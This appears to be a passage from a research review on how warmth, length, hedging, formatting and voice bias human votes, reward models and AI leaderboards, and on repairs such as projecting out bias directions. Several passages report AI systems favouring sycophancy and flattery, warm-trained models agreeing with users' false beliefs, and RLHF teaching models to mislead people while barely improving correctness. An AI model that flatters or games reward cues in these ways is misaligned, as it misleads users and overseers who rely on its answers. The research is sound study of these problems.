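Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers by 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030). Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would accept it about 67% of the time from the warm one. Warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with right answers, at 0.66 (p = 0.057), though Yazan and colleagues emphasize the result for wrong answers.

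The formula for separating persuasion from information works here too, with changes in log-odds in place of percentage points:

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{0.66+0.72}{2} = 0.69, \qquad \text{information} = \frac{0.66-0.72}{2} = -0.03$$

By this measure, the effect of warmth was almost entirely to make people more willing to accept the chatbot's answer. It did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

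The evidence is not very strong. When Yazan and colleagues analyzed right and wrong answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was smaller and no longer significant (0.47, p = 0.077). Their analysis also adjusted for people's confidence and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People gave these ratings after seeing the answer, so warmth may have influenced the ratings, and adjusting for them could distort its estimated effect. But people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a larger contrast might have a larger effect.

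Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend on habit, since 82 people visited other websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

The warm answers combined emoji, praise and a friendly closing, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The 67% is also not an estimate of the share of votes warmth would win, because no one compared a warm answer with a neutral one.

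### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Rewriting the answers in that experiment did not change their facts. Training a model to be warm changes the style of all its answers and may also change their facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, using five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They had 3,667 replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained the models on the rewritten replies.

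The warm models made more errors on all four sets of test questions. The increases ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions and averaged 7.4, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap was wider when the user seemed vulnerable or mistaken. It was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

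Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Any training might have damaged the models, so the researchers trained two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

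Unlike a change in the pace of an answer, training for friendliness can therefore make the answer less accurate. Arena can subtract the votes that a cheerful tone wins, but it relies on voters to notice the extra errors. Developers who reward warmth because people vote for it may get a less reliable model without much penalty in the ranking.

As a rough example of how the extra errors and the extra persuasion combine, suppose a neutral model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and its users accept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. They accept 100 errors, and false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 20%. If training for warmth adds 74 errors, and the friendlier tone raises acceptance by the amounts that Yazan and colleagues estimated, users accept about 184 errors, almost twice as many, and false trust rises to about 28%. Nearly all of the rise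 in false trust comes from the additional errors, because the tone also makes people accept more right answers.

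## What reward models learn from biased votes

A reward model that gives low scores to hedged answers may have learned this from human raters. But training can also turn a weak preference into a strong one, and many preference datasets also contain labels from AI models. Better voting conditions will not help a developer if the bias came from somewhere else.

### Three answers to a math problem

Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Three were recent models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of how often reward models give the best answer the highest score. The fourth was a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older model from OpenAssistant, the project that built the reward model Zhou and colleagues had tested on hedged openings.

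To test the effect of length, the researchers had a small language model attempt grade-school math problems 100 times each, and kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each right solution with more explanation and the same final answer, which raised the average for right solutions to 477 words.

A reward model that responds only to correctness should score the right solution above the wrong one equally often in both versions. The table shows how often each model scored the right solution higher. The last column gives the result after the researchers' repair.

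| Reward model | Right answer concise | Right answer verbose | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model did not reliably score right answers above wrong ones when the two were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy for verbose answers comes from scoring long text higher, not from skill at math. The four newer models had the opposite bias, toward concise answers. AllenAI's model scored the wrong answer higher 19% of the time when the right one was concise and 44% of the time when it was verbose.

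The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have made the models overcorrect. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare versions of one model trained with and without the curated data. The rewriting may also have made some explanations harder to follow or added mistakes, which would justify a lower score.

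On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. Some of that correlation may arise because longer answers are more complete. A reward model can therefore favor longer answers in general but penalize a padded solution to a math problem.

### The cost of a hedge

The researchers tested hedging with multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They wrote each answer either plainly ("The answer is...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). When they hedged only the right answer, the rate at which the reward models scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

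Fein and colleagues proposed that a hedge should ideally lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The reward models mostly lowered both. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one only 2.4% of the time.

The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain right answer above the hedged right answer on 99.7% of the questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly and on 98.6% of those where it ranked them incorrectly.

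### Projecting a bias out

The repair changes the reward model's activation, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state. If the activations for verbose answers differ from those for concise ones in a consistent direction, a developer can remove that direction before the final layer computes the score.

To find the direction, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations of verbose right answers and subtracted the average for concise right answers to the same questions. They then scaled the difference to a length of 1. Call this direction $\mathbf p$. For a new answer with activation $\mathbf h$, the repaired activation is

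$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}} = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The product $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h$ measures how far the activation extends along $\mathbf p$. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula subtracts all of it.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations for verbose answers differ from those for concise ones by (3, 4) on average. This difference has length 5, so $\mathbf p$ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the final layer computes the score by subtracting the activation's second number from its first.

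| Answer | Activation | Score | Repaired activation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | (2, 1) | 1.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |
| Right, verbose | (5, 5) | 0.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |
| Wrong | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.7 |

For the verbose answer, $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the repair subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Before the repair, the verbose right answer scored below the wrong one. Afterwards, both right answers have the same score, which is higher than the wrong one's.

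The repair works because the wrong answer also differs from the right ones in a direction other than $\mathbf p$. If they differed only along $\mathbf p$, the repair would give them all the same score.

### What the repair fixed

The repair removed most of the length penalty in three of the four newer models, as the first table shows. The small improvement in Skywork Llama 8B could be due to chance. The OpenAssistant model fell back to about 50%, consistent with its result for concise answers.

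The hedging repair used the difference between hedged and plain answers in the same way. It reduced the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to about zero. It also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, after the repair, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain right answer above the hedged one in 65.4% of cases when it ranked the plain answers correctly, compared with 33.7% when it did not.

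Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label correlated with whether the model could identify the right answer. Removing the whole direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Removing only half left Skywork Llama 8B at 0.35. A developer would therefore need to adjust how much to remove for each model.

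The researchers also varied where the right answer appeared in a list of options. The OpenAssistant model favored the last option, and the others favored the first over the last. On math questions, the repair nearly removed this bias from the OpenAssistant model but hardly changed it in the smallest Skywork model.

The repairs did little harm to overall accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before them, 69.3% after the length repair and 70.1% after the hedging repair.

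The practical benefit of the length repair was also small. When each reward model chose the best of 64 attempts at new math problems, the repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model, and none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. The newer models' scores had hardly depended on length within these sets of attempts, so the penalty on verbose answers may matter little until a language model starts padding its answers.

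### What it did not fix

The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is..." to questions that a reward model got right without it. In 24% to 63% of cases where the suggestion was wrong, the models gave the higher score to the answer that agreed with it.

Removing a direction for agreement reduced this problem in some tests, but it also made the models ignore more correct suggestions. On one dataset, Skywork Qwen 8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had originally answered incorrectly, it followed correct suggestions only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On math questions, the same change made AllenAI's model follow wrong suggestions more often. Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so a single direction cannot separate the good cases from the bad ones.

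Scores also depended on which language model's writing an answer resembled. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average correlation across the ten language models was only about 0.1 in absolute value. Some of this may reflect real quality, since the answers differed in content. Fein and colleagues doubt that removing a single direction could fix this bias, because style is closely tied to content.

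### Preferences that match the labels

If a reward model copied its biases from its training data, the features it favors should be more common in that data's winning answers than in its losing ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that can be used to check this. One reward model in the study, FsfairX, was trained on about 700,000 comparisons from many datasets. For each feature, such as bold text, the researchers tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that only one had the feature.

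| Feature | Winning answers with it | Losing answers with it | Reward model chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model's preferences matched the direction of its training data on all six features. It favored the four that were more common in winning answers and disfavored the two that were more common in losing ones. Zephyr, a language model whose preference training also yields a reward score, matched its training data only on links and affirmative tone. It had no preference about lists, and its preferences on bold text, exclamation marks and emoji were the opposite of those in the data.

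A reward model that accurately learned the small preference for bold text in the data could still produce the 95.5% result. Suppose raters choose the bold version of an answer 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model gives that version a score about 0.2 higher. Because the model always picks the answer with the higher score, it ranks the bold version first every time. A choice rate near 100% therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. To find out whether training amplified a bias, researchers would have to compare the gap in scores with the log-odds of the raters' votes.

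### When people and reward models disagree

If a reward model and human judges prefer opposite answers, that is better evidence that the model has not simply copied its raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then rewrote each result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset scored the same pairs.

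On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer when a feature was present (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, which understates the disagreement because it ignores the opposite signs. A reward model that always chose the higher-scoring answer, even when the scores were close, would make people's slight dislike more consistent, but would not turn it into a preference.

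The averages hide large differences between features. The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, so people usually preferred the list too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

The people in this test had not labeled the training data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may also be more expert, so a reward model could learn to favor jargon from such data even if nobody likes jargon for its own sake. When GPT-4o added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people valued the jargon less than the training labels would suggest.

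Some of the training labels in the combined dataset came from AI models or rules, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human preferences. The 54.4% therefore does not measure how much of the preference for jargon came from human raters.

The researchers then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly by correcting the preferences for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had chosen answers with these two features no more often than people did, so the retraining made them choose such answers too rarely. The newer models' penalty on verbose math answers may have a similar cause.

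### A few hundred biased pairs

Comparisons like these cannot prove that the labels caused a preference, so Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by adding biased labels to a dataset. They started with pairs of answers whose quality scores clearly differed and removed examples containing the format they were studying. Then they added a small number of pairs that differed only in that format, always labeling the formatted answer as the winner. Finally, they trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on other matched pairs.

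| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted examples, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. It took 100 pairs or fewer to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

This shows that biased labels can create a format preference, but not that ordinary votes have as strong an effect. The researchers constructed the added pairs rather than collecting them from raters. The answers in each pair differed only in format, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. In real votes, an answer with a list usually differs from the other answer in content too, and sometimes loses.

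Removing examples is not an easy solution either. Even without added pairs, the reward model leaned slightly toward bold text. In a related experiment, deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57% of the data. The resulting reward model had almost no format preference but was less accurate in all four categories of a standard benchmark.

### Labels from AI models

Some developers use a language model to label preference data because it is cheaper than paying people. This can introduce preferences that human raters do not share. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on their matched pairs, it chose the version with emoji 87% of the time and the version with a link 87% of the time. In Arena's style-control analysis, however, emoji did not win extra votes.

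When human and AI judges favor the same feature, the AI judges may favor it more strongly. In a dataset of human votes from Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. In a dataset labeled by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The answers in the two datasets came from different models and prompts, so the judges may account for only part of the difference.

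Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because people and AI judges saw the same pairs of answers. Three commercial language models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A reward model trained on labels from these models could learn to favor flattery even if human raters were indifferent to it.

The instructions given to the AI judge may also affect how much formatting influences its ratings. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Winning and losing answers differed less in formatting than in the other GPT-4 dataset, with bold text in 3.2% of winning answers and 2.6% of losing ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences the label less when the judge is asked specific questions, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

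### Amplification in the language model

Training a language model with a biased reward model can amplify the bias further. Zhang and colleagues used their biased reward models to train language models in two ways. In offline training, the language model wrote all its answers at the start, the reward model ranked them, and the language model learned from the rankings. In online training, the language model kept writing new answers as it learned, and the reward model kept scoring them.

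Bold text and lists became more common with both offline and online training, but online training increased them more for the same number of prompts. After one round of online training with 20,000 prompts, the model used these formats about as often as it did after offline training with 60,000. The next two rounds increased their use further. Once the model writes more answers with lists, the reward model scores those answers highly, and the next round reinforces the lists again.

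In a separate experiment, even the reward model trained without the added biased pairs made a language model use more bold text and lists. Adding bold text is an easier way to raise a score than improving an argument. The same problem can affect correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval can raise people's approval of a model's answers while barely increasing the number that are correct.

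### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct for one feature at a time, for example by penalizing length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can push a language model toward another feature that the reward model also favors.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound, both measured so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Longer answers contain more hedges, so the two features have a correlation of −0.4. The reward adds $c_L$ for each unit of length and $c_C$ for each unit of confidence. If the features follow a normal distribution, training shifts their averages by

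$$\text{length: } \frac{c_L - 0.4\,c_C}{\beta}, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{c_C - 0.4\,c_L}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the language model near its starting point. With $\beta = 1$ and $c_C = 0.2$, the results are:

| Reward for length ($c_L$) | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original bias) | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.08 | +0.20 |
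| −0.5 (penalty too large) | −0.58 | +0.40 |

The reward model rewards both confidence and length. Longer answers contain more hedges, so the reward for length at first offsets the effect of the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length leaves the reward for confidence in place, and the language model starts to sound more confident. Penalizing length too heavily makes it sound even more confident.

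Tests on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this side effect, because they would show only that the reward no longer depends on length and that its dependence on confidence is unchanged. The correction would have no side effect if length and confidence were uncorrelated in the language model's answers, because confidence would then rise by 0.20 with or without the reward for length.

Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. They constructed four starting language models and showed that the same correction to the same reward model affects each one differently. In the first, true quality improves with no side effects. In the second, quality improves but a different bias grows. In the third, a different bias grows and quality does not improve, a result they call bias substitution. In the fourth, quality falls but no other bias grows. Every test on the fixed set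 of answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer.

They also proved that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing what the language model writes after training with and without the correction. This result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. To use it, the developer must measure true quality and know which other biases to look for, and both are difficult in practice. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with at least two starting language models.

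### A length penalty in practice

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from Skywork Llama 8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer and repeated the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
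| Average stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

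It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy and raised confidence. The 15-point drop in accuracy is much more striking than the rise in confidence, and shorter answers may have left out reasoning or facts that the model needed. The penalty was also severe. In Fein and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, this reward model scored preferred answers about 20 points above rejected ones on average, so 100 extra tokens lowered an answer's score by two fifths of that gap. The same reward model also already gave lower scores to verbose math solutions. A milder penalty might have avoided much of the damage.

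Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across many prompts and subtracts that trend. When all prompts were pooled, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model that selects answers compares several answers to the same prompt. After the correction, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers within prompts on a set of general instructions. When one of them chose the best of 64 attempts at math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

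The projection repair did better in the same tests, but it made AllenAI's model worse on general instructions. With an adjustment for length, answers chosen by the repaired version of that model beat those chosen by the original in 46% of comparisons. For four other models, the figure was 51% to 54%.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight language models wrote more than 14,000 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic replies, although sycophancy did not change in the training experiment.

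Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They set this demanding standard themselves, and their finding does not mean that all 30 corrections failed. Twelve of the papers reported better results from the language model after training but did not measure enough other biases to show that none had grown.

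### Which cues researchers have traced

To fully trace a bias from raters to a reward model, a study would need votes that change with a cue when the content is the same, a reward model that was trained on those votes and shows the same bias, and a comparison model trained on votes without the cue. None of the studies described so far has all three for human votes. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with added pairs comes closest, but they wrote the labels themselves.

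| Cue | Evidence in preference data | Evidence in reward models | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | Hedged texts win slightly less often | Large penalties in old and new models | Good for the model whose training data Zhou and colleagues examined |
| Lists and bold text | More common in winning answers | Usually favored in matched pairs | Good, since added labels can create the preference |
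| Length | Longer answers win more votes | Favored by the oldest model, with mixed results in newer ones | Moderate, because developers have also tried to correct it |
| Jargon | Wins slightly more often in mixed labels | Favored more than people favor it | Weak as evidence of copying from raters |
| Emoji | No clear benefit in Arena votes | Disfavored by FsfairX, favored by GPT-4 as a judge | Depends on the source of the labels |

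Cheerful answers win more votes on Arena, but none of these studies tested whether a reward model scores the same answer higher when its tone is warmer. The sycophancy tests come close to testing this, but agreeing with a user's claim is different from being friendly.

The studies of cues outside the text measured their effect on raters, but not on reward models trained on those raters' votes. Voters on Compar:IA marked down answers that appeared all at once, and reasoning panels can change whether people accept an answer, but none of the studies trained a reward model on votes collected under these different conditions, or with different robots or avatars. The speech judges respond to loudness and delivery, but they receive the audio itself, so their behavior doesn't show whether a voice can influence a text-only reward model through the votes of people who heard it.

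## How collection protocols can control presentation effects

The operator of a leaderboard or annotation project can control many presentation effects before anyone votes, because it decides what raters see and hear. It can also adjust the scores afterwards. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard for voice models that does both. Its operator, Scale AI, sells training and evaluation data to AI developers, so it benefits if people trust its votes.

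### How Voice Showdown collects votes

People use Scale AI's chat app to talk to voice models for their own purposes. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the app shows two answers, one from the model the person was already using and one from a competing model, and asks which is better. Scale AI runs one leaderboard for written answers to spoken prompts and another for spoken answers. Together they covered 11 models in March 2026.

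| Control | What it is meant to remove | Published evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers wait until each model has produced its first token | The advantage of a quick start | None |
| Both voices have the same gender | Preferences for male or female voices | None |
| The app never uses the voice the person had selected | Recognition of the current model | Indirect |
| People hear at least three seconds of each answer | Votes from people who did not listen | None |
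| The score model includes position | The advantage of coming first | A weight estimated from the votes |
| The score model includes length and formatting | The appeal of longer or more formatted answers | Weights estimated from the votes |

The evidence for changing the voice is indirect. In the score model, the term for whether an answer came from the person's current model had a weight of about zero in spoken comparisons, from which Gosai and colleagues conclude that the voice change works. But the weight was only 0.01 in written comparisons, where people had no voice to recognize, so the current model might have had no advantage in spoken comparisons even with its usual voice. The operator could test this control by keeping the usual voice in a random share of comparisons and checking whether the current model wins more often in those.

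Matching voices by gender leaves other differences, such as pitch, accent and speed. Gosai and colleagues do not mention equalizing loudness, which had a weight of about 0.46 in the small test by Huo and colleagues. Three seconds is enough to judge a voice but rarely enough to hear a whole answer. Broukhim and colleagues, by contrast, made listeners play each recording to the end.

Position had a weight of −0.01 for written answers and 0.05 for spoken ones, where answer A always plays first. At a weight of 0.05, the first of two otherwise equal answers wins 51.2% of the votes, an advantage of about 9 Elo points.

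### What style control changed

Formatting had a weight of 0.31 for written answers, the largest of any feature on that leaderboard, and 0.07 for spoken ones. If these weights are log-odds, an answer with one extra unit of formatting would win about 58% of votes against an otherwise equal answer when both are written, and 52% when both are spoken. Gosai and colleagues do not define the unit, so the two weights may not be directly comparable. The app shows a transcript beside each recording, so voters can see formatting in spoken answers too. An operator who wanted to measure speech alone could hide the transcript.

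On the spoken leaderboard, adjusting for length and formatting changed the order of the leading models. The positions in this table are based on scores without accounting for margins of error.

| Model | Before style control | After style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 (1st) | 1075 (3rd) |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 (2nd) | 1102 (1st) |
| Grok Voice | 1024 (3rd) | 1093 (2nd) |
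| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 (4th) | 1000 (5th) |
| GPT Realtime | 962 (5th) | 1015 (4th) |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 (6th) | 973 (6th) |

Scale AI fixes Qwen's score at 1000, so the other five models' gains mean that Qwen lost ground to all of them. Gosai and colleagues attribute this mainly to length. The clearest change at the top is in the gap between GPT-4o Audio and Gemini, which grew from one point to 27 after the adjustment.

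On the written leaderboard, only Gemma3n and Voxtral Small swapped places, with Gemma3n moving ahead by two points. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 344 points to 247. Phi-4 Multimodal, in last place, gained 68 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, in first, lost 29.

### Adjusting for loading time

Scale AI's older text leaderboard instead adjusts for speed in its scoring. It shows both answers as the models write them and includes the difference in loading time in the scoring regression. Slower answers won more votes in that regression, so the adjustment lowers slow models' scores. Scale AI reports that with loading time as the only control, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th, while the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 5th to 3rd. With length and formatting also controlled, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell only to 3rd.

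This adjustment is unfair to slow models if their extra votes came from better answers rather than from the wait. Holding the answers until both models are ready avoids this problem because it requires no estimate of how waiting affects votes.

A single weight for each second of loading time may also be too simple, because on Compar:IA it mattered whether people could watch an answer being generated, not how many seconds it took.

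### Why an equal start is not enough

Compar:IA also waits until both models have begun to write before showing either answer, yet its voters still marked down answers that then filled the screen all at once. Starting both answers together therefore doesn't remove differences in how they appear after that.

For example, suppose two models each write 300 words and the app starts showing both answers after three seconds. An answer written at 100 words a second finishes at 6 seconds, and one written at 10 words a second finishes at 33. To show both at the same speed, the app would have to store the incoming text and release it at a fixed pace. At 10 words a second, both would finish at 33 seconds, so the faster model's answer would take 27 seconds longer than it would without pacing.

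Chen and colleagues recommend either showing all answers under the same conditions or recording how each one appeared and adjusting for it. The record should include whether the answer came from a cache, how fast it streamed and whether the site displayed reasoning. Streaming every answer at the same speed suits a ranking of text better than a ranking of products.

The first-token rule does not control how fast a voice speaks. In the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues, listeners tended to choose faster speech, so a model with faster voices could still gain votes in Voice Showdown.

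### What each option can remove

Some controls remove the difference in a cue between the two answers, and others estimate the cue's weight $\gamma$ or try to reduce it.

| Option | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the cue | Neither answer has it | Raters may infer it from the answer |
| Standardize it | Both answers have the same amount | Takes away real advantages, such as speed |
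| Randomize and record it | No model has it more often | Adds noise to individual votes |
| Adjust afterwards | Subtracts an estimated $\gamma$ | Misses unmeasured cues and may remove quality |
| Ask for reasons | May show which feature mattered | People may invent reasons afterwards |
| Allow ties | Raters with no preference need not pick a winner | A cue can create a preference |
| Help raters check facts | Gives substance more influence | Does not settle matters of taste |

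Adjusting ratings for a presentation cue after collection works only if the cue varies independently of the model. If one model always uses headings and its rivals never do, a regression cannot separate raters' preference for the headings from their preference for the model. The operator could solve this by removing the headings from a randomly chosen half of that model's answers. It would also need to save the version each rater saw, because otherwise a reward model would be trained on the original text with votes cast on the edited version.

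Randomizing a strong cue everywhere has a drawback, since it can add label errors that harm training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped winners and losers in an existing preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm.

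A randomly assigned cue also changes votes mostly on close pairs, but it reverses only some of those votes, so it does less damage than Wu's swaps. Standardizing a strong cue in most comparisons and randomizing it in a small share of them is therefore safer.

### Changing the order, the labels and the instructions

The order of two written answers may have little effect on which one people choose. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random. All three AI judges in the study favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Randomizing the order is therefore especially important when AI models supply the votes.

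An operator can test a label's effect by collecting votes on the same answers with and without it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) does this with chatbot answers that contain advertising. People compare the same pairs with and without an advertising label, in random order, and may declare a tie. Random halves of the votes gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of 0.966 without the label and 0.975 with it. The results are therefore repeatable, but they may still be biased.

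Raters' beliefs about a system can also change their votes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) showed people videos of either safe or unsafe driving to change their beliefs about a self-driving car's abilities. The participants then compared 15 pairs of driving videos, and the earlier videos significantly affected their preferences. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but it supports hiding model names from raters and avoiding remarks about how capable a model is.

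*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be taught to judge by a particular rule. Participants compared two paths that a vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and for reaching a goal. One rule was to choose the path that earned more points. The other was to choose the path with better decisions, even if it had not yet reached the goal.

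The researchers trained ten people in each rule and ten in neither. Each kind of training made people's choices fit its rule significantly better. In a follow-up with a new game, people trained in the points rule still followed it, but training in the decisions rule had no detectable effect. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some rules and settings but not others.

Better compliance did not always produce a better reward function, the formula that an algorithm learns from people's choices. People trained in the points rule followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to comparatively poor play. An operator who tells raters to ignore tone or formatting should therefore check whether their votes change and whether the resulting reward model improves.

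### Asking for reasons

Voice Showdown asks people who compared spoken answers whether the losing model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse. The reasons they give help developers find faults but do not affect the scores. Reports of mishearing are probably the most reliable, because users know what they said. The other two reasons are harder to check, and presentation may influence them. Visitors to Compar:IA called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

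In Wu's human experiment, 50 people each compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four comparisons per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and called it their choice. People did not report the swap in 91% of these cases (margin of error about 4 points).

Some raters defended in detail an answer they had not chosen. One had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

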